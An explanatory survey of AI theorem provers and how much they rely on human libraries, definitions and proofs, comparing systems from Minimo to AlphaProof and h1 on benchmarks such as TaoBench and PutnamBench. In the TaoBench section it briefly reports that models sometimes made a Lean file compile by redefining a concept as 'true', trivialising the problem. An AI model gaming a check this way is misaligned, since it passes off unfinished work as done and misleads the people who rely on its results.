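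TacticZero keeps several unfinished proofs open at once. At each step, it decides which one to work on, which tactic to use, and which theorems or variables to give the tactic. It can therefore learn when to abandon one approach and return to an earlier one, whereas most provers use a fixed rule for this. During training, it earned 15 points for proving a theorem with a below-average success rate and 5 for an easier one, lost 5 for a failure, and earned small rewards for progress along the way. When it failed on a theorem it had proved before, the training procedure replayed one of its earlier proofs.

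After two weeks of training on one GPU, TacticZero proved 132 of the 268 test theorems within ten seconds each. E, Vampire and Z3 proved 112 between them with the help of a learned method for choosing premises. Only 61 theorems were proved by both approaches, so together they proved 183. Learning when to backtrack also helped TacticZero, since the best fixed search rule proved 116 with the same learned choices of tactics and premises.

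Wu and colleagues did not test TacticZero against a prover that imitates human proofs, although one existed for HOL4. Gauthier, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018) had trained that prover, *TacticToe*, on recorded human proofs, and it proved 39% of 7,902 theorems with a limit of five seconds each. TacticZero's score of 49% can't be compared with this, because Wu and colleagues tested it on theorems they already knew to be provable with its tactics.

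Human proofs aren't always good examples, which is one reason to expect a learner to manage without them. A library usually has only one proof of each theorem, which may be clumsy. Wu and colleagues give the example of a theorem that if the elements of two lists match in pairs, the elements left after dropping the first n from each list also match. The human proof has about a dozen steps and separately treats the case where n is greater than the length of the list. TacticZero's proof uses induction on n, then induction on the list, and otherwise only simplifies.

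### A graded set of statements

Minimo had to invent its own problems at the right level of difficulty. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) argue that self-play mainly provides such problems, and that a large enough set of statements can provide them too. If the statements range from easy to hard, the prover can solve the easy ones first and learn from them how to solve harder ones, without anyone supplying proofs or sorting the statements by difficulty.

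To test this, they wrote a program that combines well-known inequalities into new ones. For instance, adding a² + b² ≥ 2ab to c² + d² ≥ 2cd gives a longer inequality that is still fairly easy. The program generated 5,600 statements, with combination depths from zero to six. The prover attempted the statements, trained on the proofs it had found and tried again, a method called expert iteration.

At the greatest depth, the prover eventually solved six of the 800 problems, while a version that made repeated attempts without training on its own proofs solved none. This supports the argument, but six is less than 1% of the problems, so the prover had nearly reached its limit at that depth.

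Polu and colleagues then wrote formal versions of 327 exercises, mostly from textbooks for school competitions, again without proofs. They tested the prover on 244 other competition problems, allowing one attempt at each.

| Training | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 28.5% |
| Expert iteration on statements from Lean's library | 31.3% |
| The same, plus inequalities and exercises | 33.6% |

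Before the experiment began, the prover, a language model, had already trained on 300 billion tokens of web text and 72 billion tokens of mathematical material, and then on human proofs from Lean's library. It had also been given 100 human proofs of easy inequalities. The experiment shows that a capable prover can improve without further human proofs, but not that it could have reached its starting ability without any.

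Formal statements take much less work to write than formal proofs, so the finding was useful in practice. Provers built since then have generally kept the practice and still use human material. AlphaProof helped to reach the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Its successor AlphaProof Nexus, which uses large language models, has solved nine of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026).

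### Synthetic geometry with human rules

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained AlphaGeometry without human problems or proofs, but the system relied on a geometry solver that people had built.

This solver, called the symbolic engine, has a fixed set of rules for deriving facts about points, lines, circles, angles and ratios, which it applies until nothing new follows. It can't add points to the diagram, as many olympiad problems require, so a language model trained from scratch suggests them.

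To create training data, the system draws a random diagram, has the engine derive everything it can, and traces each fact back to the parts of the diagram it depends on. Suppose a diagram contains a triangle with AB = AC, the midpoint M of BC, and various other points. The engine shows that triangles ABM and ACM have equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. The system discards the other points because the proof doesn't use them. M is needed for the proof but not to state the theorem. The example therefore teaches the language model that adding the midpoint of the base can help prove that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal.

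The model thus learns to introduce objects that the goal doesn't mention, like the inverse of an inverse in the group theory proof. The method depends on an engine that can derive a great many facts from a random starting point, and geometry has such engines because people spent decades designing them.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO problems. Its symbolic deduction engine alone solved 14 of them, so more than half of the solved problems required no learning.

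Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe the latest version in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. They tested it on all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they split into 50 problems.

| System | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry2's engine alone | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry | 27 |
| Average gold medallist | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 42 |

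The training data was still synthetic, and had grown from about 100 million examples to about 300 million. But people had also made the engine much faster and extended the problem language, raising its coverage from 66% of the problems to 88%, including problems about moving points. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from each change.

Some of AlphaGeometry2's language models were trained on other mathematics before the synthetic data, while others were trained on the synthetic data from scratch. Chervonyi and colleagues report that the two kinds learned slightly different skills and together solved more problems than either kind did alone. General mathematical knowledge seems to have helped with this task but not to have been essential.

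The failures show how much the system relied on what people had built into it. Its language could not express six of the eight unsolved problems. The other two call for techniques the engine lacked, such as inversion, which turns circles into lines. Chervonyi and colleagues note that both could in theory be solved without these techniques, but that the proofs would be longer and need more added points. Lacking a technique, like lacking a lemma, can therefore make a proof too hard for the system to find.

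*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that InternGeometry solved both of those problems, and 44 of the 50 in total, with only 13,000 training examples. InternGeometry is based on a large language model, so knowledge from human text probably made up for much of the missing synthetic data. General models can now also prove olympiad geometry problems in Lean. In *MechGeo* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took about 82 minutes to write a 569-line proof of a 2026 IMO geometry problem stated with Mathlib's definitions.

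### How much of a proof is in the statements

The experiments with human statements measure how much human proofs help a prover that already has human statements and definitions. In the one direct test, the proofs added 3.6 percentage points. This doesn't show that human mathematics as a whole helps so little, because a library without its proofs still contains a great deal of information about them.

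People have already divided the long proofs into lemmas. The proofs that TacticZero found averaged five steps, and those that Polu and colleagues' prover found in Lean's library averaged between four and five. These proofs are short because each theorem comes soon after the results it needs. To prove that n + m = m + n, for example, Minimo would have needed a second induction for an intermediate fact. A human library already states that fact, so a prover working through the library can cite it and skip the hard part, which is thinking of it.

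Human definitions also helped DeepHOL Zero, though less obviously. Its lookup could find theorems about absolute neighbourhood retracts only because people had named the concept. If every definition were expanded, the theorems would all consist of the same few basic symbols, whose weights would be close to zero, and the lookup would have almost no way to distinguish relevant theorems from the rest.

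The human proofs also determined which statements the provers trained on. A statement enters a library as a theorem only after someone has proved it, so DeepHOL Zero never trained on a false one. The other two systems had even more help because their developers kept only problems that other provers had solved or that the available tactics could prove. Minimo had no guarantee that the statements it trained on could be proved.

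None of these experiments deleted the intermediate lemmas along with the proofs, leaving only the definitions and the main theorems. In this stricter test, the prover would have to find the intermediate steps itself. If it could still prove most of the theorems, that would be much stronger evidence that provers can do without what humans contribute to a library.

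## Changing or extending the library of provers trained on one

The provers that learned without human proofs still trained on human statements and definitions. Other experiments take provers already trained on a human library and change the library. If a prover solves fewer problems when researchers replace Mathlib's definitions with equivalent ones or remove some lemmas, it was relying on the original definitions or the removed lemmas. A few systems also let a language model add its own lemmas, which shows whether a machine-made library helps a prover already trained on a human one.

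### The same exercises with two sets of definitions

The mathematician Terence Tao has written a Lean companion to the textbook Analysis I. Lean users normally take basic objects, such as the natural numbers, and many lemmas about them from Mathlib. Tao's companion builds many of these objects from scratch, and some later chapters combine its definitions with Mathlib's.

*TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states each of 150 exercises from the companion twice, once with Tao's definitions and once with Mathlib's. For the Tao version, the prover's prompt included every definition needed to state the exercise. A language model copied these definitions into a single file that Lean could compile. The model needed strict instructions, because models sometimes made a file compile by changing the problem. For example, a model might define "is a Cauchy sequence" as "true", which would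 make some exercises trivial.

GPT-5.1 wrote the Mathlib versions without adding any definitions. It revised each one until Lean accepted it, then compared what the prover had to show in the two versions. It rejected 154 attempted translations as not equivalent, about twice the number of compilation errors.

Three people with experience in Lean then judged the pairs. They rated 108 as fully equivalent and 31 as nearly equivalent, with the same idea and proof strategy but small differences in the definitions. They corrected the other 11. Elsewhere, Taylor and colleagues put the number of faulty translations at 33. The match therefore depends on careful judgment rather than formal proofs of equivalence, but errors in a few pairs could not explain the results.

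| Prover | Attempts per exercise | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, without written reasoning | 128 | 38.00% | 54.67% | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.33% | 69.33% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.33% | 70.67% | 33.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.00% | 50.00% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.33% | 72.67% | 23.3 |
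| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.00% | 64.67% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.00% | 60.67% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.33% | 70.00% | 22.7 |

The first five rows are for language models trained specifically to write Lean proofs. They lost 26 percentage points on average, or about two-fifths of their Mathlib score. The three general models lost less. GPT-5.1 solved more of the Tao versions in eight attempts than Goedel-Prover-V2-32B did in 128, although it did worse on the Mathlib versions.

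### Where the drop comes from

The gap depends heavily on how many of Tao's own definitions an exercise needs. For the 35 exercises that need none, the specialized provers averaged 67.1% on the Tao version and 68.1% on the Mathlib version. For the 34 that need ten or more, they averaged 6.4% and 53.4%.

The drop also depends on the subject. The set theory chapter has 64 of the 150 exercises but accounts for 83% of the specialized provers' combined loss. On the other 86 exercises, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 49 with Tao's definitions and 57 with Mathlib's. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, run without written reasoning, did slightly better with Tao's, solving 41 instead of 37. A different mix of chapters could have made the average drop much smaller.

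Taylor and colleagues also tested the specialized provers on the Tao versions without supplying the definitions. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 49.33% to 30.00%, and Kimina-Prover from 22.00% to 20.00%. Most of the exercises they still solved needed no special definitions or used concepts close to Mathlib's. Some proofs avoided the hard part of the exercise by using Mathlib's version of a concept.

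From this, Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers don't reliably benefit from definitions in the prompt and can even be harmed by them. The second claim seems too strong, because every prover solved more exercises with the definitions than without them, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 28 more.

### Unfamiliar definitions or missing lemmas

Taylor and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar definitions. But replacing a Mathlib definition also removes Mathlib's lemmas about it and any automation that relies on them. The prompts included what Lean needed to compile each exercise but usually omitted earlier results that a reader of the textbook could have cited.

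The choice of definitions made a large difference in one exercise, on backwards induction. Suppose that a property P holds for n, and that it holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1. The goal is to prove that P holds for every number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's definitions and in none with Tao's.

Tao defines addition by two rules, 0 + m = m and succ(k) + m = succ(k + m), and defines m ≤ n to mean that n = m + a for some a. A natural proof is by induction on a:

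- If a is 0, then n = m + 0. To conclude that n is m, one needs the fact that m + 0 = m.
- If a is succ(b), then n = m + succ(b). One needs to turn this into n = succ(m) + b, so that the case for b gives P for succ(m), and therefore for m. That takes the fact that m + succ(b) = succ(m + b).

The Natural Number Game takes both of these facts as axioms. Here, the rules build up only the first number, so each fact needs its own proof by induction. With Mathlib, the prover can cite them. Both versions of the exercise state the same theorem, but the proof is much longer when the prover has to prove these facts itself.

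Taylor and colleagues also give an example, the squeeze theorem, in which Mathlib's version looks harder. By this theorem, if a function always lies between two others that approach the same limit, it approaches that limit too. Tao's definition of a limit uses explicit distances, so a prover can find a suitable distance for each outer function and take the smaller one. Mathlib defines limits using filters, a more abstract notion that covers many kinds of limit at once. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version in two of 128 attempts and Mathlib's in none, a difference too small to show much.

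*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of a long formalization by an AI agent, fits the explanation based on missing lemmas. The agent's proofs were much cleaner when they used only objects from Mathlib, because Mathlib already had good lemmas about those objects. The agent had the most trouble with its own definitions, one of which duplicated a definition already in Mathlib.

### Changing the names and wording

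Renaming everything in a library makes it unfamiliar without removing any lemmas. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, did this with 68 problems from the Natural Number Game, using a program to replace the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems with random strings. The prompts still contained the axioms and all the earlier theorems, so a model could cite any result it needed if it could work out what the result was for.

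Li tested five models at six levels of scrambling, with five attempts at each problem. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved significantly fewer problems when the names were scrambled. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which reason at length before answering, showed no statistically significant change in accuracy. GPT-5's p-value of 0.086 was fairly close to the usual threshold, so it may have lost a little accuracy. All five models took longer to answer.

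The renamed problems still have the structure of ordinary arithmetic, which a model might recognise. Li found no answer that mentioned the original meanings, but that doesn't rule out that a model recognised the structure.

Rewording a statement is another mild change. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each of the 488 competition problems in miniF2F, a standard set, in five to 15 equivalent ways. The changes include reordering arguments and doing simple algebra. Unlike the pairs in TaoBench, each version has a certificate of equivalence that Lean can check. The provers kept all of Mathlib's definitions and lemmas.

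| Prover, with eight attempts | Validation problems: original | Validation problems: reworded | Test problems: original | Test problems: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |

The drops range from two to about seven points. They are larger on the validation problems, which developers often use to choose between versions of a model, so some of the loss may come from fitting the wording of those problems. Rewording sometimes helped, too. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B failed all 64 attempts at one original problem but solved a reworded version in all 16. Spreading 64 attempts per problem over eight wordings raised its score on the test problems from 66.8% to 68.8%.

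Scrambled names and new wordings therefore hurt the provers much less than Tao's definitions did, which suggests that missing lemmas explain a good part of the gap on TaoBench. But the experiments used different problems and mostly different models, and replacing a definition changes more than renaming it does.

Evidence from software points the other way, at least for specialized provers. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects that verify compilers, protocols and other software. Such projects define their own concepts, most of which have no counterpart in Mathlib. When the prompt included the definitions and the lemmas from other files that the original proof had used, the specialized prover Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 5.6% of the problems, compared with 41.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 31.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.2.

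Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had done better than Gemini 3 Pro on the Mathlib versions of Tao's exercises. Its poor result here suggests that training on Mathlib-style problems had not prepared it to use unfamiliar definitions, even with some relevant lemmas in the prompt. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the general models could correct each failed proof up to three times using Lean's error messages. The prompt also left out lemmas from the theorem's own file.

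A cleaner test would give provers Tao's definitions along with translated copies of the Mathlib lemmas about the same concepts. If their scores recovered, the main problem would be the missing lemmas rather than the definitions, and if not, it would be the definitions.

Taylor and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the gap may be very different for today's much stronger ones. Newer models also often work as agents that can write their own supporting results. *AutoformBench* (2026), a set of advanced problems in Lean, instructs agents to build any theory that Mathlib lacks. An agent that gives up before using 10% of its budget is told to keep going.

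### Removing lemmas and adding them

Removing some lemmas while keeping the definitions is a more direct way to measure what lemmas contribute. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes an agent that proves lemmas for Prosa, a library about whether computer systems can meet their deadlines. The full agent proved about 17 of the test lemmas. It proved 12 when it had only the files needed to state them, which contained the definitions and some basic facts but none of Prosa's higher-level lemmas. When it had the full library but no human-written hints about the proofs, it proved 15. The numbers are small, but the lemmas seem to have mattered more than the hints here.

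*CircuitProver* (2026) reports a similar comparison for 63 theorems about hardware. Adding a library of reusable lemmas about circuits raised the number proved from 58 to 63 without other guidance, and from 60 to 63 with it. The library made more difference early on. After ten unguided rounds, the agent had proved 53 theorems with the library and 43 without it. Running more rounds partly made up for the missing lemmas.

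Some experiments only remove the prover's ability to look up lemmas. In *LeanCat* (2025), a set of problems in category theory, an agent running Gemini 3 Pro solved 17.5% of the medium problems when it could search Mathlib and 7.5% when it had to rely on memory. Without search, it solved none of the hardest problems.

The result was different on competition problems. Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026), in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, gave five models relevant Mathlib entries, a map of how important theorems relate to one another, both, or neither. On miniF2F, none of these additions raised any model's score by more than three points. Two of the models were versions of Goedel-Prover-V2, which its developers made by training the general model Qwen3 further on Lean proofs. These two versions scored 33 to 38 points higher than the Qwen3 models they came from.

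This doesn't show that a library is unimportant, because every model could cite Mathlib in every condition. The additions only pointed to entries that might help, and competition problems depend less on specialized lemmas than category theory does. The gain from further training doesn't show the value of human proofs either, because Goedel-Prover-V2's training included expert iteration, so it learned from some of its own proofs.

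### A library of 20,000 lemmas that went almost unused

Machine-made lemmas helped both the GPT models that Ota and colleagues tested and the established provers that Wernhard tested. In both cases, a program with fixed rules chose the lemmas. LEGO-Prover, which turns informal proofs into formal ones for the proof assistant Isabelle, uses a language model to choose lemmas. One part of the system writes the proofs, while another proves lemmas that might be useful, revises them and adds them to a shared library. Its developers reported that the growing library raised its score on miniF2F.

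In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined the logs released by LEGO-Prover's developers. LEGO-Prover had stored more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 were available to the prover in the final attempts that solved a problem. One lemma appeared word for word in the solutions to two different problems. Counting lemmas whose names appeared in two solutions raised the total to six.

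The lemmas were often too specific to use again. One of them states that

(2 + 3) × (2² + 3²) × (2⁴ + 3⁴) × … = 3^(2ⁿ) − 2^(2ⁿ)

where the product has n factors. A mathematician would probably store the general version, in which any a and b take the place of 2 and 3 and the left side has an extra factor of b − a. That version would apply to many other problems, while the stored one helps only when the numbers happen to be 2 and 3.

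A lemma might still help as an example to imitate. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested this in *LLM Library Learning Fails* by rerunning the system with newer models and measuring how much of each lemma reappeared, in the same order, in the proofs. Many proofs borrowed heavily from a lemma, but two proofs almost never borrowed from the same one. This method would miss a lemma that the model had completely rephrased.

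They also found that each LEGO-Prover attempt used six to 14 times as much computation as one by the baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, which keeps no library. The original comparison gave both systems the same number of attempts. In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models, giving LEGO-Prover fewer attempts so that both systems used about the same amount of computation.

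| Language model | Baseline without a library | LEGO-Prover, full run | LEGO-Prover, same computation as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

LEGO-Prover kept a clear lead only with Llama 3.1. To test whether the library was responsible, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped the system from sharing lemmas between problems. It solved 30.9% of problems without sharing and 29.0% with it. LEGO-Prover may have helped Llama 3.1 by breaking up problems and revising failed attempts, but reusing lemmas did not contribute.

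To save money, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested GPT-4o on only a fifth of the problems, and o3-mini and Qwen3-14B on a tenth, so those results are rough. Competition problems may also have too little in common for any library to help. They stress that their results don't rule out language models learning a useful library. They also found that reuse alone isn't enough to raise scores. AgentOptimizer, which writes Python functions for solving word problems, reused its functions but scored no higher than a baseline without them.

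### A small library that provers do use

*DreamProver* describes a system that tries to avoid storing lemmas that are too specific. It learns a separate library for each subject, from about 100 training problems in the main tests, and starts with no lemmas of its own. It alternates between two stages, which its developers call wake and sleep:

1. In the wake stage, it tries to prove the training problems using its current lemmas. If it can't prove one directly, it splits the problem into smaller statements.
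2. In the sleep stage, it groups similar statements from these attempts and asks a language model for a more general lemma that would help prove the statements in each group.
3. It discards duplicates, proves the remaining lemmas and adds them to the library. When the library is full, it drops the lemmas that it has used least.

After five rounds, each library has fewer than 100 lemmas. The whole library fits in every prompt, so the system doesn't have to select which lemmas to look up.

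The main control was the same system without the library. The test used GPT-5.3-Codex as the language model and 154 inequalities that were not among the training problems.

| Version | Inequalities proved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One round of learning instead of five | 76 |
| One round, without grouping similar statements | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| One round, looking lemmas up as LEGO-Prover does | 61 |

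The library nearly doubled the number of inequalities proved, but only when the system had grouped and refined the lemmas. A large store of specific lemmas was no better than none.

DreamProver looks less dominant next to Hilbert, an agent that also splits problems into parts but keeps no library from one problem to the next. Hilbert proved 89 of the same inequalities with the same language model. DreamProver's lead was larger in number theory, with 37 problems to 16, and in combinatorics, with 26 to 17. It also used about half as many output tokens as Hilbert on the test problems. That figure appears to leave out the tokens used to build the libraries, which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues would include, though their share per problem would shrink as the system used a library on more problems.

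Unlike LEGO-Prover's lemmas, many of these transferred to new problems. Across the three subjects, 83 of the 155 stored lemmas appeared in proofs of test problems, and 118 of the 167 successful proofs used at least one. Repeated use was common only for inequalities, where 35 lemmas were used 93 times in total. In number theory, 29 lemmas were used 37 times, so most helped with only one test problem.

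DreamProver also did well in areas that Mathlib covers poorly. Of 122 difficult theorems about machine learning, GPT-5.3-Codex proved 59 when it had relevant axioms and theorems in its prompt, and DreamProver proved 95 with the same model. GPT-5.3-Codex alone wrote each proof in one go, so some of the gain may come from DreamProver splitting the problems up.

DreamProver shows that a language model can choose lemmas that help with new problems, which LEGO-Prover did not show. It provides less evidence about whether a prover could do without human mathematics. Its developers note that most of its lemmas are well-known theorems, which probably appeared in the human writing used to train the language model.

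## How bare-axiom provers compare with the strongest provers

By late 2026, the strongest AI provers were settling open research problems, while bare-axiom provers had got as far as proving textbook exercises in logic and basic facts about addition. The strong provers learn from human libraries, but they also have much larger networks, far more computing time, general knowledge from human text and a vast supply of problems, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the library.

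### Self-play with a pretrained model

Dong and Ma's (2025) Self-play Theorem Prover (*STP*) is trained in much the same way as Minimo. Its conjecturer trains on its own statements that the prover could only just prove, so it learns to generate harder ones as the prover improves.

Chen and Li note that Minimo learns from scratch, while STP begins with pretrained language models. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), STP's prover also practises on existing theorems alongside the new conjectures. STP therefore tests what self-play can add to human material, rather than what self-play can do without it.

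STP generated 51.3 billion tokens during its training in Lean and proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a large set of problems translated from ordinary mathematical language. The previous best result was 13.1%, from expert iteration, in which a prover trains on its own proofs. Dong and Ma explain that expert iteration soon stalls because the prover finds too few correct proofs to learn from. New conjectures of the right difficulty keep giving the prover more proofs to train on.

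The final model solved 65.0% of miniF2F's test problems with up to 3,200 attempts at each. It solved only 8 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, which come from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

Choosing what to prove remained difficult even with pretraining. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics, even when the seed statements are diverse. A lay summary of *STP* calls the method a step towards AI that keeps improving "without needing more data from humans". That is fair if "more" is kept, because STP starts from a model pretrained on human data.

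### AlphaProof and its million human problems

AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with the learning method of AlphaZero. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the network first trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate the steps of human proofs from libraries such as Mathlib. It started learning from its own proofs only after these two stages.

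To supply AlphaProof with problems, Google DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million human-written problems into Lean. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the AlphaProof paper, this produced about 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem. Some translations are bound to be wrong, and a wrong translation can easily be a false statement. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can learn from false ones too. Minimo learned from false conjectures only by relabelling its failed proof attempts.

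For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). It generates millions of variants of the problem and trains on them while still trying to solve the original. This is self-play around a target that people chose. AlphaProof doesn't have to judge which theorems are worth proving, because a variant is worth proving if it helps with the target.

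At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Some solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, together earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) lists AlphaProof's reported computing use in TPU-days, each a day of work by one of Google's AI chips. Translating the human-written problems took 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning. Test-time learning took another 500 TPU-days for each problem. Google DeepMind thanks the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible".

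### The strongest results of late 2026

AlphaProof's results now look modest. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) connects general-purpose language models to Lean through a simple loop. The model edits a file, receives Lean's error messages after every edit, and submits the file as a finished proof. If an outside checker rejects the proof, the model writes a summary of its findings and continues. One successful attempt produced 1,123 summaries, and the longest ran for 95 hours.

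With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in the current version of PutnamBench with one run per problem, and it solved the other two in further attempts. STP had solved eight PutnamBench problems the year before. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad, at about $8 each, and 90 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam.

Moalla and colleagues also tried h1 on 236 research problems listed as open, and it settled eight. One concerns colouring each whole number from 1 to N red or blue. If N is large enough, some k equally spaced numbers must have the same colour, and W(k) is the smallest such N. For k = 3, 4 and 5, W(k) is 9, 35 and 178, so the ratio W(k)/2ᵏ is about 1.1, 2.2 and 5.6. h1 proved that this ratio grows without limit as k increases.

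The system also found mistakes in problem statements. It disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture that was missing a hypothesis.

h1 depends heavily on human mathematics. Its models learned from human text, and every file it edits starts by importing all of Mathlib. With tools for searching the library, testing fragments of proof and inspecting goals, it solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems in one test. Without them, it solved 49. This is only weak evidence about the library, though. A tool for testing fragments recovered most of the loss by itself, and the model could cite any Mathlib lemma it remembered in either case.

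The hardest computer-checked results concern the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In September 2026, OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem by proving that a smooth outside force can make solutions to these equations "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Live Science covers this result in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). About 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours to find the proof, according to Moalla and colleagues. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge made heavy use of AI to prove that blow-up can happen without an outside force. Their proof also has a computer-checkable version. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

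### The gap in one table

NanoProof, a much smaller prover, makes a more useful comparison with Minimo. Kripner and Straka built it as an open version of AlphaProof that a university group could afford to train. Its network has a billion parameters and started from random weights. They trained it on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. It then practised on about 97,000 competition-style problems that other researchers had translated into Lean. It solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems, with 16 attempts at each.

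| System | Human input besides axioms and rules | Model size and compute | Hardest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Hints on how to search | 8.45 million parameters, 288 GPU-hours for all experiments | succ(n) + m = succ(n + m), by induction |
| Ota and colleagues' program | Almost none | About 1.2 million proof attempts | Nine of 30 textbook logic problems |
| NanoProof | Mathematical text, Mathlib proofs, 97,000 problems | 1 billion parameters, about 290 chip-hours | Half of miniF2F's test problems |
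| STP | Pretrained language model, existing theorems | 51.3 billion tokens generated after pretraining | Eight of 644 Putnam problems |
| AlphaProof | Text and code, Mathlib proofs, a million problems | 3 billion parameters, about 302,000 TPU-days | An Olympiad problem that five contestants solved |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | Frontier language model, Mathlib with search tools | Size and training compute undisclosed | Eight open research problems |
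| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | Frontier language model | Size undisclosed, 10,000 agents for 88 hours | A Millennium Prize problem |

The figure of 3 billion parameters for AlphaProof comes from DAIR.AI's summary, but *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* gives 30 billion. The TPU total includes test-time learning on all 244 miniF2F test problems.

The results in the last column come from different tests, so they rank the provers only roughly. Ota and colleagues' program and GPT-5 both attempted the Kleene logic problems, but those results don't settle the ranking either, because the problems provide only bare axioms and GPT-5 has learned to work with a library. Minimo would be at just as much of a disadvantage on Putnam problems stated in Mathlib's language.

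### Why the library can't take all the credit

AlphaProof had access to Mathlib and Minimo did not, but the systems also differed in other ways. AlphaProof's network was about 350 times as large, and it used about 25,000 times as much chip time as all of Minimo's experiments combined. It was pretrained on hundreds of billions of tokens, then practised on some 80 million statements, compared with 1,000 in a run of Minimo. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, and comparing the two systems can't separate their effects.

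Results from h1 show how much factors other than the library can matter. On the 100 algebra problems, h1 solved 43 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 81 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90 with GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models could cite everything in Mathlib, though their budgets differed. The software around the model also matters. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash with the same budget in h1 and in an earlier loop called AxProverBase. It solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems in h1 and 18 in AxProverBase.

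Extra computing time can't explain most of the difference between Minimo's few facts about addition and NanoProof's half of miniF2F. NanoProof's final run took about 290 chip-hours, almost exactly the total for Minimo's experiments. The comparison is rough, because the chips may not have been equally fast and Minimo's hours covered three areas of mathematics and several repeated runs. Even so, most of the difference must come from NanoProof's human input, larger network or design.

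It still isn't clear which of the human sources helped, because Mathlib's proofs, the general text and the translated problems all went into the same system. Kripner and Straka trained on human proofs first because producing valid and varied proof steps in Lean is itself difficult. Minimo avoids that difficulty by working in Peano, which lists the possible steps. So one benefit of the human proofs may be that they teach a network to write Lean, as distinct from teaching it mathematics.

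Kripner and Straka tried an extra round of training on 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub, but left it out because they saw no improvement. Their data, code and weights are public, so others could repeat the run without the Mathlib proofs, or without the general text. Each repeat would take a few hundred chip-hours and would test the need for the omitted material far better than any comparison between Minimo and AlphaProof.

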